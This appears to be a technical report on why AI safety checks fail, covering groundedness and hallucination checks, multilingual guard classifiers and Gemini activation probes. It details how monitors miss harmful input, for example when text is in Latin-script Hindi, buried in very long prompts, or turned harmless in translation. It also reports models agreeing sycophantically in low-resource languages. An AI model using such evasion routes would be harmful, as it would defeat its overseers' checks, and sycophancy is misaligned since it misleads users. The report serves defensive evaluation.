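A reference-based factuality check works only if the system has a reference that is true and current, contains the answer, and applies to the question the customer is asking at that point in the conversation.

| Precondition | How it might fail at the bank | What the check is likely to return |
|---|---|---|
| A reference exists | The application sends no passages | An error or no verdict, depending on the software |
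| It is true | The fee schedule has a typing error | "Grounded" for the wrong fee, "ungrounded" for the right one |
| It is current | The document store holds last year's schedule | "Grounded" for the old fee, "ungrounded" for the new one |
| It contains the answer | The passages describe foreign transfers but omit the fee | "Ungrounded" for any specific fee, true or false |
| It belongs to this question and turn | The passages are about business accounts, but the customer has a personal one | "Grounded" for a fee that does not apply |

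Search systems tend to obscure a missing reference that would otherwise be easy to detect. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, whereas a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even if none contains the answer. The groundedness check then compares the model's output with those matches and returns a verdict as usual.

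Passages that contain only part of the answer cause a different problem. Suppose the search finds the sentence "Domestic transfers are free" but misses the list of exceptions on the next page. An assistant that repeats the sentence gives a supported but misleading answer. Some checks accept such answers by design. For example, under the instructions for judging hallucinations in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an incomplete answer counts as faithful if the source supports what it includes.

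A correction feature can be dangerous when the reference text is about the wrong person. In another of Microsoft's examples, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, the source has Jane, and the check changes Kevin to Jane. If the application had attached the wrong patient's record, the correction would put another person's name on Kevin's summary.

Bedrock also scores how relevant the answer is to the question. In AWS's example, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded in the source but irrelevant to a question about the capital of Japan. The score catches off-topic answers like this one, but it would probably not catch the business fee, because a fee is a relevant answer to a question about fees and the score doesn't test whether the passage applies to this customer.

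Agents have a similar problem when they fill in the details of a tool call. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that 51% to 57% of the hallucinated values in these details also appeared somewhere in the conversation. The bank's assistant might, for instance, request a refund using the amount of a different transaction the customer had mentioned. A check that only searched the conversation for the number would find it and approve the refund.

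### Grounding checks in conversation

Matching an answer to the right question and the right source is harder in a conversation. A customer who has asked about transfer fees might continue with "And for students?" If the application sends the check only this message, the input does not show that the question is about transfers. If the application sends every passage from the earlier turns, the check could count a passage about businesses as support for an answer about students.

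Bedrock's Classic tier, which the bank uses, is unsuited to conversation because it lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. For example, an answer might score lower because it apologises for a late transfer. For conversational answers on the Standard tier, AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7. Both tiers limit the question to 1,000 characters, which restricts how much of the conversation an application can include with it.

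Bedrock uses the Classic tier unless the operator specifies otherwise. If a company has moved to Standard and an engineer later adjusts the threshold through Bedrock's API, the update replaces the whole policy, and Bedrock resets the tier to Classic unless the engineer specifies Standard again. The check keeps returning scores and applying the company's threshold, but the scores now come from a tier that does not support conversation and may not support the customers' language.

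Microsoft's check has two task settings, one for summaries and one for questions and answers, and its example request has a field for a single question. Microsoft lists customer support chatbots among the uses but doesn't document how the check handles a question that depends on earlier turns, so an operator would have to test this on real conversations.

HallDetect's results suggest that it works poorly on dialogue. On dialogue summaries, 78% of the flags from even its best version were wrong, and Oukelmoun and colleagues do not consider its lead over the other methods large enough for practical use. They also report that splitting a text can separate a pronoun from what it refers to, so the check finds contradictions that are not there. Summarizing a dialogue is a different task from replying in a chat, but both depend on tracking such references.

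### "Absent" and "contradicted" are different labels

Developers measure error rates on labelled examples, and the people or programs labelling them may disagree about what a hallucination is. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two definitions. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it includes any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is false.

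Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927" is a hallucination under the faithfulness definition, because the reference doesn't contain the date, but not under the correctness definition, because the date is true.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small language models, and a person labelled all 900 for factual correctness. They then asked other models to judge the answers. The person had accepted 147 of the answers from one model, Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these when its instruction was based on faithfulness to the reference text. It flagged only 40 when the instruction distinguished claims missing from the text from claims that contradicted it, but it also missed 17 hallucinations, compared with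 none before. An entailment model, the kind of component HallDetect uses in its third step, flagged 138 of the 147 at its standard threshold.

The results also depended on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of the 147 under the faithfulness instruction and 24 under the other, so two strong models interpreted the same faithfulness instruction very differently. Because the references in this experiment were short answers, claims were missing from them unusually often. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG, where an unsupported statement is a problem even if it is true. Before relying on a published error rate, an operator still needs to know which definition it uses.

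A judge can also make the opposite error and accept a statement that is missing from the source. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found that language models tended to do this when the statement was true and matched what they had learned in training. In the interest-rate example, a judge that had learned of the rise to 5% might approve that answer although the source does not support it. The approved answer would be correct only by luck, since the judge's own knowledge also goes out of date.

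The labels used to evaluate these checks may be wrong. When Peisakhovsky's team re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources, they found errors in 128 of them. If a check had correctly flagged one of those 128, it would have been counted as a false alarm.

### Thresholds and the price of a low false alarm rate

Two checks with the same overall score can make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 2,675 texts from RAGTruth. The judges included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider, a cheaper model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts and gives a probability for each. Both scored 82.7% on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hallucinated and sound texts that a judge classifies correctly. But Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated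 texts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

About 35% of those texts contained hallucinations. If a company's assistant hallucinated in only 2% of its answers and the judges' error rates stayed the same, about 30% of Perplexity Decider's flags would be correct, compared with 6% of GPT-6 Sol's. A company that automatically corrects every flagged answer might prefer Perplexity Decider despite the hallucinations it misses, because each false alarm could damage a good answer.

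Improving an assistant can make a factuality check's flags less reliable. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a probe that uses the activations of a separate model as that model processes the answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 score, which falls with both misses and wrong flags, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. A bank that switched to a more accurate model and kept its old threshold might see a similar drop.

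Operators sometimes try to improve a judge by letting it reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that this usually raised accuracy but could make the judge worse at catching hallucinations under a strict limit on false alarms. Reasoning first raised the accuracy of Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, from 72% to 83% across six datasets. But when the researchers capped the false alarm rate at 1%, reasoning first reduced the share of hallucinations the model caught from 46% to 35%.

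This happened because reasoning pushed the judge's scores towards 0 or 1, so its mistakes received scores almost as extreme as its correct verdicts. A stricter threshold then removed many correct flags along with the wrong ones. But on questions about Covid, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 71% of hallucinations with reasoning and 27% without it, at the same 1% limit. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79%. An operator who turns on reasoning should measure the check again at the threshold the system will use, since a rise in accuracy is little evidence of how well the check works at that threshold.

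### Testing whether the passages contain the answer

One remedy is to test the passages before relying on them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible answer to the question. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. The test needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before the model writes anything. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the test on 115 difficult cases, its labels matched human labels in 93% of them.

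The same study found that models decline questions less often once they have received passages, whether or not the passages help, which is why such a test is useful. On one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without passages and 19% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% without passages and 52% with them.

Telling a model to decline when the answer is missing does not reliably prevent it from answering. Chen and colleagues gave that instruction to twelve openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose passages did not contain enough information. The researchers then built a separate test, RINSE, which scores whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them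 together.

Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked them correctly 84% of the time, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and took about 37 milliseconds per question. It had a more modest effect as a gate in front of the twelve models, which still answered an average of 51% of the questions with insufficient passages, down from 64%. They also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient passages, 78% instead of 86%. About 80% of the answers that the models had given without sufficient passages would still reach the groundedness check.

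Blocking every question with insufficient passages also blocks correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly from what they had learned in training. The team therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's estimate of its confidence. Among the questions that models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

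Neither test establishes that the passages are true. Joren's definition allows a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, because a live system has no correct answer to compare it with. An outdated fee schedule and the article about eating rocks would both pass. A single verdict also works poorly when the passages answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, for which the right response is to answer the covered part and decline the rest. It also reports that instructions to abstain help more when evidence is missing than when it is misleading.

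### Date limits and second sources

To catch outdated sources, an operator can attach a date to each document and set a maximum age, which should depend on the subject. A bank might reject an interest rate more than a day old, whereas a page that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066, another of Microsoft's examples, can be used indefinitely. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current. Its example request has no separate field for a document's date, however, so the application would have to enforce the limit.

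A date limit will not catch a rate that changed this morning or a document that was wrong from the start. The limit should use the date the fees took effect, because an old fee schedule may get a new creation date if the bank copies its files to a new server.

A second source can catch some errors that a date limit misses. The bank could compare the fee schedule with the database that its payment system uses to charge customers. A mismatch would show that at least one is wrong, but not which. The two could also match and both contain the same error, especially if one is a copy of the other. The article about eating rocks was on two websites, so a system that only counted sources would have treated the original as confirmation of the copy.

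Whether a groundedness check reveals a disagreement between sources depends on how it combines them. In HallDetect, a claim with 0.97 support from an old schedule and 0.95 contradiction from a new one would score only 0.02, so HallDetect would probably flag a short answer containing that claim. Bedrock evaluates all the sources in a request together, so a bank that wants to know whether two documents agree about an answer would need to send each one in its own request.

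### A verdict for answers the check cannot judge

Many checks return only "grounded" or "ungrounded". *SURE-RAG* (2026) uses three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient. Its system gives the user an answer only if the label is "supported" and refuses otherwise, but the other two labels help the operator find out why it refused. A rise in refuted answers suggests the model is misreading its sources, while a rise in insufficient ones suggests the search is failing or documents are missing.

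A fourth label, "cannot be checked", would apply when a precondition of the check fails, for example because the reference is too old or the application cannot match it to the current question. "Insufficient" means that the check compared the answer with a valid reference and did not find enough support. In the interest-rate example, a bank that limits references to one day old would get the "cannot be checked" label for the July 2024 source, and the correction feature would not change the 5% answer.

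The system can show the label only when it can detect that a precondition has failed. A program can compare a date with a limit, but it cannot detect a typing error in the only copy of a fee schedule. The check will still mark answers that repeat the error as "supported".

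## Classifiers that work only in some languages

A correct and current fee schedule does not help the bank's groundedness check if the check cannot judge an answer in Hindi. Guard models and other safety classifiers also work well in some languages and poorly in others, but they usually return a verdict in all of them.

### How a classifier gets its language range

Most safety classifiers start as a general language model that has already learned from text in many languages, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train the model further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Most labelled examples are in English, so developers often translate them to cover other languages.

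In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a classifier in 13 languages and hoped it would also work in related ones, so that training in Hindi, for example, would help it judge languages similar to Hindi. They started with XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Similar languages tend to get similar numbers, so they used these numbers to sort the 100 languages into eight groups. They picked one or two languages with plentiful data from each group, then trained the classifier on about 30,000 English examples and their translations into the other 12 languages.

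CREST's training largely carried over to languages it was not trained on. A version trained only on Hindi had an average F1 score of 86.1 out of 100 in Sindhi, slightly above the 85.6 of a version trained on Sindhi. The larger CREST model averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages (those with little available data) that were not in its training set. But the non-English tests were machine translations, like the training data, so they are weak evidence of how CREST handles text people write in those languages. Its stated coverage of 100 languages comes from XLM-R's pretraining, and the paper gives separate results for only a minority of those languages.

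A classifier like this returns a score even for messages in a language it cannot classify reliably, because no step in the calculation requires it to understand the text. XLM-R splits a message into fragments, usually parts of words, and can do this with almost anything a user types. It converts the fragments into numbers, and a final layer uses those to choose "safe" or "unsafe", whatever the language. In a poorly covered language, words tend to break into more fragments and the numbers carry less information about meaning. Bansal and Mishra suspect that this is why CREST was less reliable in Icelandic.

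A classifier can give a confident score based on a shortcut rather than the meaning of the text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a guard model that rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Its developers had translated only the harmful training examples, so the model had learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably harmful.

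### What suppliers document

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages, and the supported languages differ from check to check. The content filters cover about 80 languages in the Standard tier but only English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier.

| Bedrock check | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter, Standard tier | Tuned and tested | Not listed |
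| Content filter, Classic tier | Not listed | Not listed |
| Denied topics, Standard tier | Tuned and tested | Tested, not tuned |
| Personal-data filter | Tuned and tested | Not listed |
| Word filter | Not listed | Not listed |
| Grounding check | Not listed | Not listed |

Suppose the bank uses the Standard content filter to screen messages and the Classic grounding check to screen answers. The filter can classify a threat that a customer types in Hindi, but the grounding check doesn't support Hindi and may approve a Hindi answer that gives the wrong transfer fee. An employee who tests the new service with Hindi insults will see them blocked, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that both guardrails work in Hindi.

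Moving the grounding check to Standard may not solve this. AWS's page on safeguard tiers lists many more languages for Standard, but its language page lists only the same three for grounding checks and doesn't distinguish between tiers. The bank would need to run its own tests in Hindi before relying on the upgrade.

Microsoft says that its groundedness check supports only English, but that its API "doesn't restrict non-English submissions". A Hindi answer therefore gets a verdict in the usual format, with no error message.

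### False alarms and misses by language

After discovering the shortcut, HaloGuard's developers translated both harmful examples and harmless ones on the same topics into 46 languages. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two released models.

| Language group | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
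| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic, including Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The model's reported false alarm rate averaged 23.9% across languages, but the model flagged about two-thirds of the harmless requests in two of the groups. The other released model, with five times as many parameters, still flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic requests and missed more of the harmful ones (9.3%) than the smaller one did. The English figures are unclear because the paper gives the smaller model's false alarm rate as 4.3% in the text and 22.1% in the results table.

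It is unclear why the model did poorly on Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute the weak results to limited training data, saying that harmful examples made up a smaller share of the data for these two groups than for any other. But in their own breakdown, the share was 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, higher than the 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model did far better. Adding more harmful examples might therefore not fix the problem.

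False alarms on this scale would soon bring complaints. Misses are harder to notice, so a language can look well served while getting very little protection. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults, and harmless messages that resemble hate, such as those that quote it to object to it. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the messages. The table shows the results for two guard models, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

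| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models could barely tell hateful messages from harmless ones in Hindi. Given one of each, each model gave the hateful message the higher score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In English, the models did so 84% and 87% of the time. Yet both had their lowest false alarm rate of all eleven languages in Hindi, so an operator who counted only complaints about blocked messages would think that Hindi speakers had the best service.

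The larger version of Qwen3Guard did no better in Hindi than the version with 0.6 billion parameters, which also scored 54%, although the smaller version did much worse in nine of the other languages. Upgrading a guard model could therefore raise its average score without better protecting some users. Both guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so the differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates, which may not apply to the models' normal use.

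Using one threshold for all languages can also cause problems. A toxicity classifier in the same study typically gave harmless messages a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful statements and flagged 42% of the harmless messages in French, compared with 25% and 58% in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would only have traded one kind of error for the other, because the classifier did not reliably score hateful messages above harmless ones in either language.

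### Is English always the safest language?

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, found evidence for the common view that safety declines steadily as the data available in a language shrinks. In 38 languages, they presented six open models with users' opinions, including some about illegal activities and drugs, and measured whether each model gave a higher probability to a reply that agreed or to one that refused or disagreed. The models favoured agreement more often in five languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in languages with plentiful data. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points.

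The decline varied between models. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M favoured agreement about as often in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in high-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those low-resource languages. Both models did much worse in the five languages that this training left out.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) challenge the common view more directly. They sent 315 requests, most of them harmful, to commercial models in ten languages, repeating each request ten times for each of 61 combinations of model and randomness setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged most of the resulting 1.9 million responses, and its judgments largely agreed with those of human reviewers on a sample.

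Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. Little of this difference seems to come from Grok misunderstanding the Bengali requests and giving useless answers that looked like refusals. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

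The reversal is less widespread than the number 22 suggests, because most models appear several times at different settings, and Grok accounts for 16 of the 22. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. The reversal recurred in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of requests, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the first set.

Both studies measured how models respond to users, whereas the bank's input filter is a separate classifier with its own training data. If a bank used Grok, the model might refuse more harmful requests in Bengali than in English while the bank's guard model caught fewer. The results for separate guard models don't fit a steady decline either. Shah and colleagues class Arabic as high-resource, and PolyGuard's training data included it, but PolyGuard was far worse at separating hateful from harmless messages in Arabic than in Polish. An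 operator can use the amount of data in a language to guess where a check may be weak, but needs to test that check to confirm it.

### Scripts, mixed languages and dialects

A supplier may list a language as supported without covering every way people write it. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, or switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. In Sabadin and colleagues' study, a keyword filter with a Hindi word list in Devanagari missed every hateful statement written in Latin letters. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, so the guard model learned little from those translations about Hindi in Latin letters.

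To isolate the effect of the script, *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested guard models on the same 2,049 prompts in three forms of Bangla (Bengali): its own script, Latin letters, and a version with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each model classified as safe.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
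|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Changing the script roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, while mixing in other languages had little effect. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that the model, which was built specifically for Indian languages, classified about 84% of Hindi prompts correctly in its developers' own tests, close to its 87% in English. A developer's score for a language is therefore a poor predictor of how well a guard model handles that language in another script.

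BanglaShield, the researchers' own classifier, was trained on examples of all three forms, which probably explains much of its success. But its scores may overstate how well it works. Most of the safe test prompts were customer-support requests that the researchers had generated from templates, and the training data contained similar requests, so the classifier could partly rely on recognising the templates. The mixed prompts were also artificial, because a program had replaced individual words without following the grammar people use when they switch languages.

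Dialects are even harder to account for, since no language list includes them. Research reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other English tweets. When annotators knew a tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to label it offensive, so part of the bias came from the training labels. A system that records the language of each message only as "English" cannot detect this failure.

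### Harm that depends on local culture

Translated examples reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. Even a perfect Hindi translation of a test set written in the United States may include questions about how to steal Social Security numbers, which customers in India don't have, and omit fraud involving Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test about local cultural norms, than on its translated tests. The larger CREST model had an F1 score of 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, compared with 84.9 on an English version of an Indian safety test. Llama Guard scored 26.9 and 82.2 on the same two tests. The smaller CREST model scored 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, higher than the larger one, so size did not solve the problem. The score gaps between the two tests may partly reflect differences other than culture.

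Native speakers in Zhang and colleagues' study examined 30 translations that were accurate but unusually hard for models to handle safely. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, including American racial slurs and references to the FBI. Sometimes the translation sounded less threatening than the original. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but it suggests that an operator should ask local speakers which harms to test for, as well as whether the translations are correct.

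### Identify, route, translate and test

An operator can deal with many of these failures by sending each message to a check that suits its language. For the bank, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Identify the language and script of each message.
2. Send it to a check with evidence for that combination.
3. If no such check exists, translate the message into English and use the English check.
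4. Test each route separately, from the original message to the final verdict.

Each step can introduce errors. The program that identifies the language is itself a classifier that supports only some languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight such programs. One, LangDetect, had an average F1 score of 91 on languages it supports but 42 when the tests included other languages. Such a program may, with high confidence, label an unsupported language as a similar one it supports, and the message then goes to the wrong check.

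Informal writing causes further errors. GlotLID, the best of the eight on average, scored 93 on professional translations but 72 on tweets. On sentences that mixed Hindi and English, the most successful tool identified both languages only 0.44% of the time. Across all the language pairs tested, the tools found only one of the two languages about half the time, with a bias towards dominant languages such as English. A message that mixes Hindi and English could therefore reach the English filter without any indication that part of it is in Hindi.

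Detecting the script is easier, because Devanagari characters have their own Unicode range. The bank could send messages containing Devanagari to its Hindi checks and use the customer's language setting as a clue when a message is in Latin letters. If the language is still uncertain, it could run both the Hindi and English filters and block the message if either flags it. This would catch more threats but also raise more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, the two together could flag up to 10%.

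*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, compares classifying a message directly with translating it into English first. The best translation system beat the best off-the-shelf direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. It won in only three of seven languages against classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test. Translation helped most where its quality was high, which tended to be in languages with plentiful data. A multilingual guard is therefore the better first choice if the operator has evidence that it works on similar messages. Otherwise, translation is a reasonable alternative, but it is likely to help least in the languages that direct classifiers also handle badly.

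Translation can turn a harmful message into a harmless one. In one test request that Zhang and colleagues examined, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A language model may also refuse to translate a harmful message. If the system passes a refusal such as "I can't help with that" to the English filter, the filter will approve it because it is harmless. HaloGuard's developers found such a refusal, in Swahili, stored in their training data as a harmless example.

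HaloGuard now compares each translation with typical refusals in several languages and discards those that are too similar, because the translation model may have refused the request instead of translating it. An operator could do the same before classification and treat a refusal as a failed check instead of a safe message. Using another model to check translation quality is less reliable. In a trial with Amharic, an Ethiopian language, HaloGuard's checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate.

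These errors compound. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful Hindi messages, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and any message that goes wrong at one step passes the filter.

| Step | Harmful messages still on track |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified as Hindi | 900 |
| Translated with the harmful meaning intact | 810 |
| Caught by the English filter | 729 |

The English filter alone misses 10%, but the whole route misses about 27%. Testing only the filter would not reveal most of these failures, so the fourth step has to begin with real messages in the original language.

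Groundedness checks raise a further problem because they also judge text that the system generates. The bank could have its model answer Hindi questions in English, check each answer against the English fee schedule, and then translate it into Hindi. This keeps the groundedness check within its supported languages, but if the translation turns a minimum fee of 300 rupees into a maximum, the error reaches the customer because nothing checks the translation. The bank would need a separate check on the final text, such as comparing its amounts and conditions with those in the English answer.

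### How many test items each language needs

A large test set can contain little evidence about a particular language. Suppose a supplier tests a filter on 1,000 harmful items, 50 of which are spread evenly over ten languages other than English. Each of those languages has only five items. If the filter missed all five in Hindi, the overall miss rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

Even if the filter caught all five items, it could still miss almost half of the harmful messages in that language. If the true miss rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of catching all five is (1 − p)⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so zero misses in five rules out only miss rates above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The table shows how many items are needed to rule out lower miss rates.

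| Harmful items tested, with zero misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most filters miss some harmful items, so comparing languages takes more test items. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter's usual error rate is 10%, about 200 items per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language where the rate is 20%, and about 800 give the same chance where it is 15%. Each language needs that many harmful items to measure misses and as many harmless items to measure false alarms.

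Small tests can also make a filter's error rates look different across languages when they are the same. If a filter has a true error rate of 10% in all ten languages and is tested on 100 items in each, the best and worst results will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. With 400 items per language, the average gap is still 4.6 points. Before concluding that a filter works worse in one language, an operator should compare the observed gap with the gap expected by chance.

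A test for the bank would have 800 messages, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones in Devanagari and the same number of each in Latin letters. Hindi speakers who know the bank's customers should write the messages or choose them from real conversations, because a translated set would mostly measure how well the filter handles translations.

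## Inputs that are longer or built differently from the training data

The bank's second expansion let customers upload statements and complaint letters. Even if the application copies the text of each upload into a message for the input filter to scan, the filter may fail because its developers tested it on short messages. A threat in a fifty-page letter is a tiny fraction of the text. Even when nobody is trying to evade the filter, some pages may fall beyond its length limit, and the harmless text around the threat can change the verdict.

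### How a probe scores a text

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026, has some of the clearest evidence on the effect of input length. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. The probes use the lists from a middle layer. The model computes these numbers anyway, so probes need little extra computation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that capturing such numbers from another model added at most 0.07% to the processing time.

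The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. It then averages the scores of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling:

score of the text = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ is the list of numbers for the first token, and w is the list of weights. The system flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

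The average score falls as harmless text accumulates around a harmful request. Suppose a request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The table shows the score of the whole text under three methods. The weighted average gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, to imitate an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The last method averages every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

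| Length of the text in tokens | Plain average | Weighted average | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.74 | 4.00 |

The plain average falls below the threshold once the text is longer than 250 tokens. The weighted average stays above it until about 200,000 tokens, then falls below it too, because even very small weights add up when there are enough harmless tokens.

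### What happened to the Gemini probes

The DeepMind researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, all but 41 of them short prompts. They then created long prompts by combining requests with large amounts of code, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. For comparison, the researchers also instructed several Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

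| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The four classifiers had similar miss rates on short prompts, but on long prompts the mean probe missed almost every attack. It also flagged very few harmless prompts, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

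A summary score can hide this failure. The researchers combined the error rates for nine kinds of traffic into one weighted figure. Under an early set of weights, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks had a weighted error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 13%. The researchers later made misses count five times as much.

Attention probes were among the best classifiers the researchers tried on public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same sources. But they failed on the long prompts because those prompts were so different from the training data.

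### Repairs that raise false alarms

A natural fix is to use the highest score anywhere in the text instead of an average. MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. Another design computes a weighted average within every 10-token window and keeps the highest average. The researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts.

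| Repair | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe with the highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe switched to MultiMax after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

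The last two probes caught every long attack but would be unusable in a coding assistant because they flagged so many long harmless prompts. The 20-head probe flagged only 1.1% of short harmless prompts, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

Taking the maximum token score causes false alarms because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Averaging over a window probably helps because one odd token rarely pushes the average of ten tokens above the threshold.

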